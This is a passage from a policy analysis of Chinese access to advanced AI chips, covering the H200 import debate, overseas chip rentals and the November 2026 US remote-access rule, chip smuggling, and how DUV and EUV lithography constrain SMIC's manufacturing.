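Officials seem to have been looking for a compromise from the start. Geopolitechs reports that they saw any purchases as a temporary way to ease a shortage of advanced training chips, and were considering tying each company's quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought. They apparently knew about the shortage without hearing of it from the AGI-Next speakers.

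The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of CSET, published a study of this debate by Wang and Delach, two student analysts. They read official Chinese media and commentary by writers close to policymakers, and grouped the arguments they found. They don't say how many articles they read or how they chose them, so their study can show which arguments people were making but not how common each one was. They found one main argument for buying, that a lack of advanced chips was holding back Chinese AI, and four against:

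- Washington could cut off the supply.
- Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers when they most needed them.
- The chips might contain backdoors.
- Developers would become more tied to Nvidia's CUDA software.

Some of their evidence is probably about a different chip, the H20. They cite a July 2025 interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, for the claim that the H200 available to China was inadequate for training trillion-parameter models, but Nvidia wasn't allowed to sell the H200 to China then. They also cite a more relevant December commentary in *Economic Daily*, which argued that a temporary relaxation of the controls couldn't restore trust in American supply.

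Official media are also a poor guide to what companies wanted. An executive who wanted American chips had little reason to argue for them in *People's Daily* while the government was promoting Chinese ones. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says the technology companies "cautiously signaled" their need for Nvidia chips because they knew it was politically sensitive. A Chinese trade website described the reaction to the H200 as unenthusiastic, according to ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026), but the companies' orders suggest otherwise. DW reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered more than 2 million H200s worth over $50 billion. That is nearly as much as China's biggest internet companies spent on all capital investment in 2025, so the three companies probably didn't expect to receive every chip, but they clearly wanted many.

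### How well the suggestion fits each speaker

The timing makes lobbying plausible. The report of a pause in H200 orders came out three days before the summit. Quartz explains that Beijing wanted to discourage a last-minute rush to buy while it decided whether to allow the chip and on what conditions. Two of the companies that wanted H200s, Alibaba and Tencent, had researchers on the panel.

Lin's remarks fit the lobbying explanation best. He said serving customers left too little compute for research, and the H200 was much better for training than anything his team could buy from a Chinese supplier. But Alibaba also designs AI chips. Wang and Delach note that early in 2026 it released the Zhenwu 810E, intended for both training and inference. Importing H200s would help Alibaba's model team but might hurt its chip business, and Lin's hope that Chinese companies would design models and chips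 together suited the chip business better. He also may not have been speaking for Alibaba. Earlier in the panel, in Geopolitechs' version, he said that in theory he couldn't comment on company strategy.

The lobbying explanation fits Yao Shunyu of Tencent less well. Buying H200s wouldn't help China make lithography machines, his main concern about hardware, and the chip would be badly out of date by 2029 or 2031, the period the panel was discussing. An official persuaded by Yao might well have put more money into Chinese toolmakers instead. Yao didn't argue that China should buy American chips until it can make its own. He was optimistic about China's chances, and in ChinaTalk's translation he said that once others had shown an approach to work, Chinese teams could do better with "very few GPUs", which would weaken a request for more.

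Tang Jie had the least to gain because the US Commerce Department had put his company, Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. The American rule published three days after the summit excluded listed companies, even as remote users. Tang couldn't have known the exact terms when he spoke, but he had little reason to expect Zhipu to get the chip. Zhipu might still have benefited indirectly if larger companies moved to H200s and left more of the other chips available. That seems a weak reason to challenge government policy, especially for a company that, according to ChinaTalk, focuses on state customers.

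Alibaba and Tencent also had a more direct way to make their case, since officials had asked about their demand in December. A public complaint might have added pressure, but it could also have annoyed the people making the decision. The speakers didn't talk about chips until the moderator's last question, so a planned campaign seems unlikely unless they had seen the question beforehand.

Nobody mentioned the H200, but this is weaker evidence against lobbying than it looks. If companies were as cautious as MERICS says, a speaker lobbying for the chip would probably have talked about compute in general, as Lin did. But almost any complaint about compute could then count as lobbying, which makes the claim that speakers were lobbying hard to disprove.

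Lin may have hoped that officials would hear him and allow more imports, but there is little reason to think the speakers as a group had that aim.

### Investors, funders and recruits

The speakers had audiences besides Beijing. Zhipu's shares had started trading in Hong Kong two days earlier, so investors would have been interested in anything Tang said. Saying that the gap with the United States might be widening was not an obvious way to raise the share price, but it could have helped him by lowering expectations and giving Zhipu a reason to spend heavily on research. He also had good news for shareholders, as customers were already using Zhipu's coding models heavily.

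Officials who fund research were probably a more important audience. Tang said the government could improve conditions for innovation, and according to Geopolitechs' summary, he also wanted less pressure on start-ups and fairer competition between large and small companies. Li made the only direct appeal for compute. He wanted more capital and chips for young researchers, so that in three to five years China might have several people like Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder. He was certainly trying to influence people with money, but the government could respond with grants, subsidized computing time or Chinese chips without allowing any H200 purchases.

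Young researchers were also potential recruits, and Tang and Lin both praised their willingness to take risks. Yao, who was making his first public appearance since joining Tencent, had reason to sound confident about Chinese AI if he wanted to recruit talented people. His optimism may therefore have been as self-interested as Lin's pessimism.

### Why the motive doesn't settle whether the complaint was true

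The speakers may have had an interest in saying that Chinese labs were short of compute, but readers can check that claim against evidence that doesn't depend on the speakers' motives.

Some of these complaints predate the H200 offer. In July 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to TIME. Washington was blocking the H200 then, so Liang couldn't have been asking Beijing to let it in. He may have hoped to influence Washington, but he described much the same shortage as Lin did a year and a half later.

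The companies' treatment of their customers is better evidence of a computing shortage, because it cost them money. According to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026), Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their previous level in January, the month of its stock market listing. It raised prices in February and March and refunded some subscribers in April. Moonshot repeatedly restricted access to Kimi. A newly listed company is unlikely to turn away most of its new subscribers just to make a point about chip imports. The shortage was real, but this doesn't prove that export controls caused it, because demand for AI agents was also rising fast.

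The speakers' motives matter more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as Lin's statement that serving customers used the vast majority of his team's compute. If he was lobbying, he had a reason to exaggerate. The upper end of his estimate of the American lead seems too high, but he could have guessed wrong on stage without meaning to mislead anyone.

Private records from before the summit would be the best evidence of what the speakers intended. The analyst's suggestion would look much stronger if Alibaba's government relations staff helped Lin prepare his remarks, or if the remarks closely followed what Alibaba had told officials in December. It would also help to know whether Li sent out his questions in advance and which officials the organizers had invited.

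Later statements from the speakers' companies are less useful. On 27 March, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, were on another panel in Beijing. Trivium China's *China’s AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026) describes it as a warning about the same problem. Nvidia still hadn't delivered any H200s to China, so both men would have had reason to complain whether they were lobbying for the chip or were just short of compute.

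Beijing's later approvals don't show that the speakers had lobbied successfully either. On 23 January, less than two weeks after the summit, Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) reported that regulators had approved, in principle, preparations for purchases. But officials had been considering limited purchases since December, and the day after the summit Semafor described China as "reportedly poised to approve" them. Domino Theory's *Nvidia’s H200 Is Headed to Chinese Military Firms* credits a long lobbying effort by Nvidia's Jensen Huang on both sides of the Pacific.

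Beijing didn't give up its policy of self-reliance either. In late April, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang still said that Chinese AI had to follow "the path of independent innovation", according to Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026). When officials planned a limited opening in July, they wanted companies to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs, as Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?*. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer quoted in the article, thought Beijing might allow imports because Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Officials could have reached that conclusion without hearing from the AGI-Next speakers. ByteDance, which had no speaker on the panel, received the same approval in January as Alibaba and Tencent.

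## Renting Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips outside China

In mid-January 2026, days after the AGI-Next summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese AI companies were negotiating to use Nvidia's Rubin chips in data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Nvidia had presented Rubin that month but hadn't shipped any yet. American rules barred it from selling Rubin or Blackwell chips to China, so the companies were discussing using Rubin remotely, without bringing the chips into China. Nvidia had publicly named American customers for Rubin but no Chinese ones, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* says this prompted the Chinese companies to look for it abroad.

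The Journal described talks about a future chip, but Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia's earlier chips abroad for at least a year. Rented chips made up the largest part of the computing power in Zakaria's estimate.

### How a company rents chips abroad

A cloud company buys the chips, installs them in a data center and signs a lease with the customer. Companies that specialize in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds. The customer's engineers, who may be in Beijing or Singapore, send their code and training data to the data center and download the finished model.

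The data can cross the border quickly. A trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 13 minutes to download over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Sending the 35 trillion tokens of text that Meituan used for LongCat 2.0 over the same connection would take about 31 hours, assuming four bytes per token.

The arrangement was legal because the cloud company kept ownership of the chips. Under the 2023 rules, ByteDance couldn't freely buy B200s even for a data center in Malaysia, but a Southeast Asian company could buy them and rent them to ByteDance.

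BIS concluded in January 2009 that export controls didn't cover computing power supplied through the cloud and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. Under BIS's interpretation, a company exports something when it ships a machine abroad or lets someone abroad download controlled software, and a customer who only runs programs on a remote machine receives neither.

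BIS took this position years before anyone trained a large language model. By 2026 it had the strange result that Tencent could apparently use B200s in Osaka without an American license or Beijing's permission, even though putting the much less powerful H200s in Shenzhen required a license for its supplier and permission from Beijing.

### ByteDance in Malaysia and Tencent in Japan

ByteDance worked with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, on plans for about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $70,000 per chip, including its share of the system. Investors set up Aolani in late 2023, and it has rented H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. Aolani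 says its customers don't own the chips or have any claim to them.

The planned cluster would have as much computing power as 82,000 H200s, about eight times that of the first 10,000 or so H200s ByteDance received in China in the summer. Running at 40% of full speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in 18 days.

ByteDance intended to use the cluster for research outside China and for its customers worldwide. It earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, so it might have wanted some of these chips abroad even without export controls. The Journal also reported that ByteDance was in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

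Tencent's chips near Osaka are owned by Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI data centers in 2024. Benzinga's *Tencent Taps Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that Datasection was renting B200s to a single major customer through a third party. People familiar with the deal identified the customer as Tencent. Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts, mostly tied to this customer, which had most of Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips for three years, with options to extend. Tencent told the Financial Times that its use of cloud services was "transparent and legal".

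Alibaba was also renting chips, and in November 2025 both it and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Semafor says they were using H20s, which would be surprising, since Nvidia had weakened that chip for the Chinese market and sold better ones elsewhere. It may have confused the chips they rented with the ones Washington had stopped them from buying in April. Alibaba was already training models abroad when Lin complained at AGI-Next that his team had too little compute.

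### What renting costs

The two big deals allow a rough comparison between renting and owning. If Datasection's $1.2 billion covered all 15,000 chips for three years, the customers were paying $80,000 per chip, or about $3 an hour. If it covered only 10,000, they were paying $120,000 per chip, or about $4.60 an hour. Buying the chips in ByteDance's cluster would cost about $70,000 each. Three years' rent therefore exceeds the price of the hardware, and the customer has no chips at the end. But the rent also covers the building, electricity and staff, which an owner would pay for separately. Renting probably costs more than owning the same chip, but not several times more.

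Chinese companies couldn't legally own a B200 in China. They had to choose between renting one abroad and buying a weaker chip, so many would have accepted a higher rental price.

According to Tom's Hardware, customers who rent may have to share capacity or wait for it, depend on the operator's schedule for new chips, and have less freedom to adapt the system. People in the industry told the Journal that renting Blackwell had been expensive and awkward. These problems are probably worse for a start-up looking for a few hundred chips than for Tencent, which could lease most of a batch for years. Distance matters little for training, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building. China's limits on transferring personal data abroad are a bigger problem for some projects, because a company can't freely train a model in Malaysia on conversations with its Chinese users.

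Renting also leaves a company more exposed to changes in American policy. If the rules change, a foreign operator may end a lease to protect its own supply of chips, while an H20 already in a Chinese data center keeps working.

### Smuggling

Smugglers bring chips into China without the license American law requires, whereas rented chips stay abroad. Zakaria's estimates suggest smuggling has supplied less than half as much computing power as renting. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors said a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China. No court had convicted any of the three by mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms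 rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

### From the House bill to the November rule

In 2025 Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to restricted technology accessed through the cloud. He told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the existing restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The chip measures proposed for the defense bill also cover renting, so Congress might restrict it without passing Lawler's bill separately.

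The House vote didn't change the law, and the limits on remote users in BIS's January rule applied to chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China under a license. Tom's Hardware nevertheless suggested in January that the leases had just become legally doubtful.

The administration acted in November, after a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that shortly before Huang resigned, Nvidia had told its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

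Chinese companies anticipated the new rule. AsiaOne reported on 12 November, four days before the rule came out, that some had asked data center operators about reserving Nvidia chips abroad and that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same. Smaller labs were considering similar steps.

BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

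### How much compute is "significant"

The rule controls the supply of chips to data centers, whereas Lawler's bill would let the government regulate remote access directly. Under the rule, anyone who exports an advanced chip, or moves it between or within foreign countries, needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in its briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

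A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo the same way. A lease can require a license wherever the data center is, whether in Malaysia, Japan or the Middle East. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as a Chinese customer, while a Malaysian company using the same data center doesn't.

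Compute is significant when these customers have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. For B200s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

It would take about 757 H200s to reach the same limit, but only 85 Rubin chips, so a customer could rent one rack of 72 Rubin chips without a license requirement, but not two. The leases that Chinese companies had made or discussed were far larger:

| Lease or proposed lease | B200 chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
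|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | about 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| Tencent, Japan | up to 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | over 7,000 | 252 million | 21 |

Below the limit, a lab can still run experiments and train moderately large models, but it cannot compete with the leading American labs. At 40% of full speed, 333 B200s would take about six months to perform the roughly 10^25 operations that LongCat 2.0 needed, and more than five years to perform 10^26.

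Splitting a large lease between several data centers wouldn't necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS counts data centers together if they are connected so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A lab training one large model across several sites would probably have to link them in this way. But it could run different experiments in unconnected data centers. This could be an important gap in the rule, since experiments and other research use much more compute than final training runs.

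The law firms' summaries also don't make clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data center's Chinese customers combined. Morrison Foerster refers to compute for "companies", while Wiley's briefing refers to "an entity". If each customer counts separately, many start-ups could rent chips in the same data center. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up compute to be key issues in the public comments.

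The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The Commerce Department said these systems didn't pose the same national security threat, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance run very large systems of this kind. The same chips could train a language model, so the exemption depends on companies accurately reporting how they use them.

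Data centers in the United States may be another exception, because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, and chips in those data centers stay in the country. Lawler's bill would avoid this problem if it gave Commerce authority over remote access wherever the chips were.

### Licenses for five countries

The rule separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data center has Chinese customers. It describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", a concern about smuggling as much as renting. (Another part of the rule covers the factories that make and package advanced chips.)

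Companies headquartered in the United States don't need these licenses for their own data centers in the five countries, as long as BIS receives monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft could therefore keep building in Malaysia without applying for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor would need a license. But the exemption seems to cover only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company would still need a license to supply its foreign data centers if they gave Chinese customers more compute than the general limit allows.

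If a seller doesn't know that a Malaysian company plans to rent its chips to ByteDance, the data center test alone might not stop the sale. The five-country requirement makes the seller apply to BIS anyway, which lets officials ask who the customers will be. Officials don't get that chance in Japan, where Tencent's chips are, unless the seller knows about the Chinese customer.

### What happens to existing leases

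Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted compute have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to receive a license. This may be difficult because BIS is short of licensing staff.

Operators that continue without a license will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS's main power over an existing data center is the threat to cut off new chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that bought its chips legally could point out that BIS had treated cloud computing as outside its rules since 2009. Its case would be weaker if it took on large Chinese customers after the rule came out, because BIS treats such a change of use as a new transfer that can require a license.

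Few operators would want to test this in court if they needed more chips. Datasection planned to install more than 100,000 Nvidia processors in Japan, Australia and possibly Europe, and it would need American approval to do so if BIS restricted its supplies. Losing Tencent's business would be expensive, but probably not as bad as losing access to Nvidia's chips. An operator that already had all the chips it wanted would have less to fear, at least until those chips became outdated.

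Third parties make enforcement harder because the data center test depends on what the supplier knows. Tencent's arrangement with Datasection, for example, went through a third party. The rule is meant to address this by requiring data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A company that doesn't ask who the chips are ultimately being leased for may therefore find it difficult to claim it didn't know.

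Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than adding one company to the Entity List. That seems right if BIS enforces it, because many operators serve Chinese companies and new ones could replace any that Washington listed. But the Commerce Department's commitment is uncertain. Commerce publicly attributed the rule to other parts of the government, and AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had resisted blacklisting Megaspeed when four agencies favored it. The government did add Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist on 24 November, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

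President Trump could also soften the rule in negotiations with Beijing. He met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day it took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries still disagreed over AI chips and export controls. China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures two days before the meeting, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

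### The first effects

Some sellers went further than the rule required and told neoclouds they wouldn't supply chips if the neoclouds rented any of the computing power to Chinese companies, according to two people cited by CNBC. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, contrasts this with Nvidia's own policy, which let customers rent up to half their chips to Chinese firms. Sellers may have found it simpler to refuse all these rentals than to check how much compute each Chinese customer would get. If many sellers do the same, the practical limit for new leases will be much closer to zero than to 333 B200s.

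Thousands of B300s, a later Blackwell chip, went up for sale after the rule took effect. Their owners had intended many of them for data centers serving Chinese companies. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month, a small drop for a market that had just lost some of its largest customers. This suggests that other customers were willing to rent most of the chips, though prices may not have fully adjusted yet. Asian data centers were already looking for American customers, and the easier these are to find, the less reason operators have to seek licenses to serve Chinese ones.

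Malaysia has more to lose than most countries, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Data centers and cloud computing made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the government told operators to follow the American rules. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators reserved large amounts of electricity in advance to lock in the price, expecting Chinese customers to use half of it. This is one unnamed person's guess, and some of those contracts may have been speculative from the start.

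At first, existing leases matter more to Chinese labs than canceled projects. Zakaria thought the labs were renting about a million H100-equivalents, over a third of his total for China. Some of that capacity may be below the limit or used for recommendation systems, and BIS may license some of the rest. But if Chinese companies lost most of it in February, the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong might not be enough to replace it, and Beijing had not yet let those in.

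## Lithography: why the missing machines matter

A Chinese company that can't import American chips or rent them abroad has to use chips made in China. At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu listed what China needed to take the lead in AI and put a breakthrough in lithography machines first. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and it has never sold one to a Chinese customer. Finer patterns let a chipmaker fit more transistors, the switches that do the arithmetic, into each square millimeter, and smaller transistors usually need less energy.

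### How a machine prints a pattern

A lithography machine is essentially a projector, according to ASML's *Lithography principles*. Printing one layer of a chip takes five steps:

1. The factory coats a silicon wafer, a disc 30 centimeters across, with photoresist, a material that changes chemically where light hits it.
2. The machine shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer.
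3. Lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on a small part of the wafer.
4. The machine moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, and continues until copies cover the wafer.
5. The factory washes away part of the photoresist, etches the material underneath and strips off the rest of the photoresist.

A chip has dozens of layers. The factory repeats the steps for each one and has to line up every new pattern with the layers below it.

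Light spreads out as it passes through a fine pattern, which blurs the image on the wafer. A simple formula gives the finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

In a row of evenly spaced lines, the pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half that distance, roughly the width of a line. The wavelength of the light is given in nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, and ASML gives 0.25 as its physical limit. According to ASML's *Pushing k1 further*, engineers lower k1 by adjusting the angles of the light, which ASML's DUV machines do with 4,000 separately controlled mirrors, and by distorting the mask's pattern so that it prints correctly.

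The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. They are called immersion machines because they keep a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. In air the numerical aperture can't exceed 1, but with water it reaches 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and most have an aperture of 0.33. With typical values of k1, the results are:

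Immersion DUV: 0.27 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 39 nm

EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

Better engineering can't close this gap. Even with k1 at its limit of 0.25, an immersion DUV machine prints a half-pitch of 36 nm, and it would need an impossible k1 of 0.09 to reach 13 nm. ASML's newest EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to about 8 nm at a k1 of about 0.32.

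Light at this shorter wavelength is hard to work with because air and glass absorb it. An EUV machine has to operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, and its mask has to reflect the light too.

### Finer patterns from the older machines

Chipmakers can still print finer lines with DUV machines by building up one pattern in stages, which is called multiple patterning. In the simplest method, the factory splits the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every second line, then prints the remaining lines, which have to fall exactly between the first set. Each exposure has a pitch of about 77 nm, and together they produce a pitch of 39 nm.

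Another method needs only one exposure for the lines themselves. The factory prints coarse lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, and the remaining film forms twice as many. Repeating the process produces four times the original number.

The results can be seen in a phone chip that Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart. SMIC made the chip, Huawei's Kirin 9030, on its finest process, N+3. The measured pitches are close to what the formula predicts:

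| Method | Smallest pitch by the formula | Pitches in SMIC's N+3 chip |
|---|---|---|
| One DUV exposure | about 77 nm | upper wiring, 80 to 82 nm |
| DUV, lines doubled | about 39 nm | lower wiring, 38 and 40 nm |
| DUV, lines quadrupled | about 19 nm | lowest wiring, 32.5 nm |
| One EUV exposure | about 26 nm | none |

SMIC could have printed the 32.5 nm wiring in one exposure on an EUV machine. With DUV, it had to print a coarse pattern and double the number of lines twice, and each doubling takes extra rounds of coating and etching. The method also produces long, unbroken lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them where the circuit needs gaps.

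The extra exposures take machine time. ASML's best immersion machine can expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). If one layer needs three exposures, the same machine finishes that layer on 110 wafers an hour. A factory short of lithography machines therefore produces fewer wafers when it makes finer patterns.

Alignment is another problem. That machine positions one pattern over another to within about 2.5 nm. If two masks each miss a common reference layer by 2.5 nm in unrelated directions, they will typically be about 3.5 nm out of line with each other, more than a fifth of the half-pitch of SMIC's finest wiring. Doubling the lines avoids some of this error, but small variations in the first pattern carry over into the final one. Ahmad and Wagner found that the width of SMIC's finest wires alternated between 21.5 and 24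 nm.

Each added step raises the risk of ruining a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* reports that Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at the chip research firm TechInsights, expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" for this reason. He inferred this from the chip's design, since SMIC doesn't publish its yields.

ASML's most advanced EUV machines cost more than $200 million each, compared with nearly $90 million for an immersion DUV machine, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). EUV can still be worth the price for the finest layers, because one exposure replaces many other steps.

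### Process names and SMIC's finest process

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process with a length, such as "7 nm" or "5 nm". Decades ago the number matched a real dimension of the transistor, but it no longer does. Ahmad and Wagner class SMIC's N+3 as a 7 nm process, yet its finest wires are 32.5 nm apart and its transistor gates 57 nm apart.

Comparing a single dimension can also mislead. Intel's 18A process is named after 18 angstroms, or 1.8 nm. The finest wires in the 18A chips Intel has shipped are 36 nm apart, slightly coarser than SMIC's. But Intel's process can fit about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area, partly because it moves the power supply to the back of the chip.

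The number of transistors per square millimeter is a better guide. N+3 has about 113 million, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process from 2020. TSMC's first 5 nm process has about 138 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, though some press reports have called it a 5 nm process.

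SMIC has moved through three versions of its 7 nm technology. It was shipping N+1 chips by 2022. N+2 appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, and N+3 in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, by Lapedus, dates TSMC's first 7 nm process to 2018, so SMIC was about four years behind with N+1. With N+3, it was about five years behind. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, from CEIAS, a Slovak research institute that studies Asia, puts the gap at three to five years. Neither comparison accounts for cost, and TSMC was making 2 nm chips by 2026.

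Chips with similar transistor density can perform differently. On one set of tests, Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of the gap comes from Apple's better design and part from the newer TSMC process used to make its chip.

SMIC may be able to go further without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 could match the density of TSMC's first 5 nm process, and that an N+5 with power supplied from the back of the chip could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimeter. Both are engineering estimates, not announced products. N+4 would need quadrupled lines in more layers, and they expect it to take longer and cost more than the last step did. So far, the lack of EUV has made progress more expensive but hasn't stopped it.

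### Who controls the machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines. In 2024 it also had 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines, and Nikon of Japan had the rest, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate. This gives the Dutch government a great deal of influence over Chinese chipmaking, and Washington has spent years trying to shape how the Dutch use it.

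The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and the Dutch stopped one in 2019. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied that one had reached the country (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

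Governments restricted DUV machines later and less completely. In October 2022 Washington limited sales of American equipment to advanced Chinese chip factories and barred Americans from helping to run them, which also affected servicing. Japan introduced licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines that September. A year later the Dutch took over licensing of two older immersion models that Washington had already restricted. In December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 more types of equipment and put about 140 more companies on the Entity List. BIS had made no further substantive change to the equipment controls by the time ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* appeared in 2026.

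These rules leave a sizable gap. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project. Some Chinese factories, though not SMIC's most advanced ones, can still import ASML's NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning. SMIC makes its best chips on machines it already has, so it depends more on maintenance and spare parts than on new purchases.

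The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China and stop the servicing of machines already installed at SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which Washington would apply its own to their companies through the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Lawmakers later dropped a blanket ban on one type of etching tool and softened the language on servicing.

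The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that by July supporters expected it to join the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defense bill. That was still the plan in early December.

The Dutch government strongly objects to the bill. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He said the bill could leave ASML unable to do any business in China. According to Reuters reporting cited by Ma (2026) in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, he was working against the bill with the European Commission, Germany and France,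 and if it passed he would consider countermeasures and ask Washington not to enforce it.

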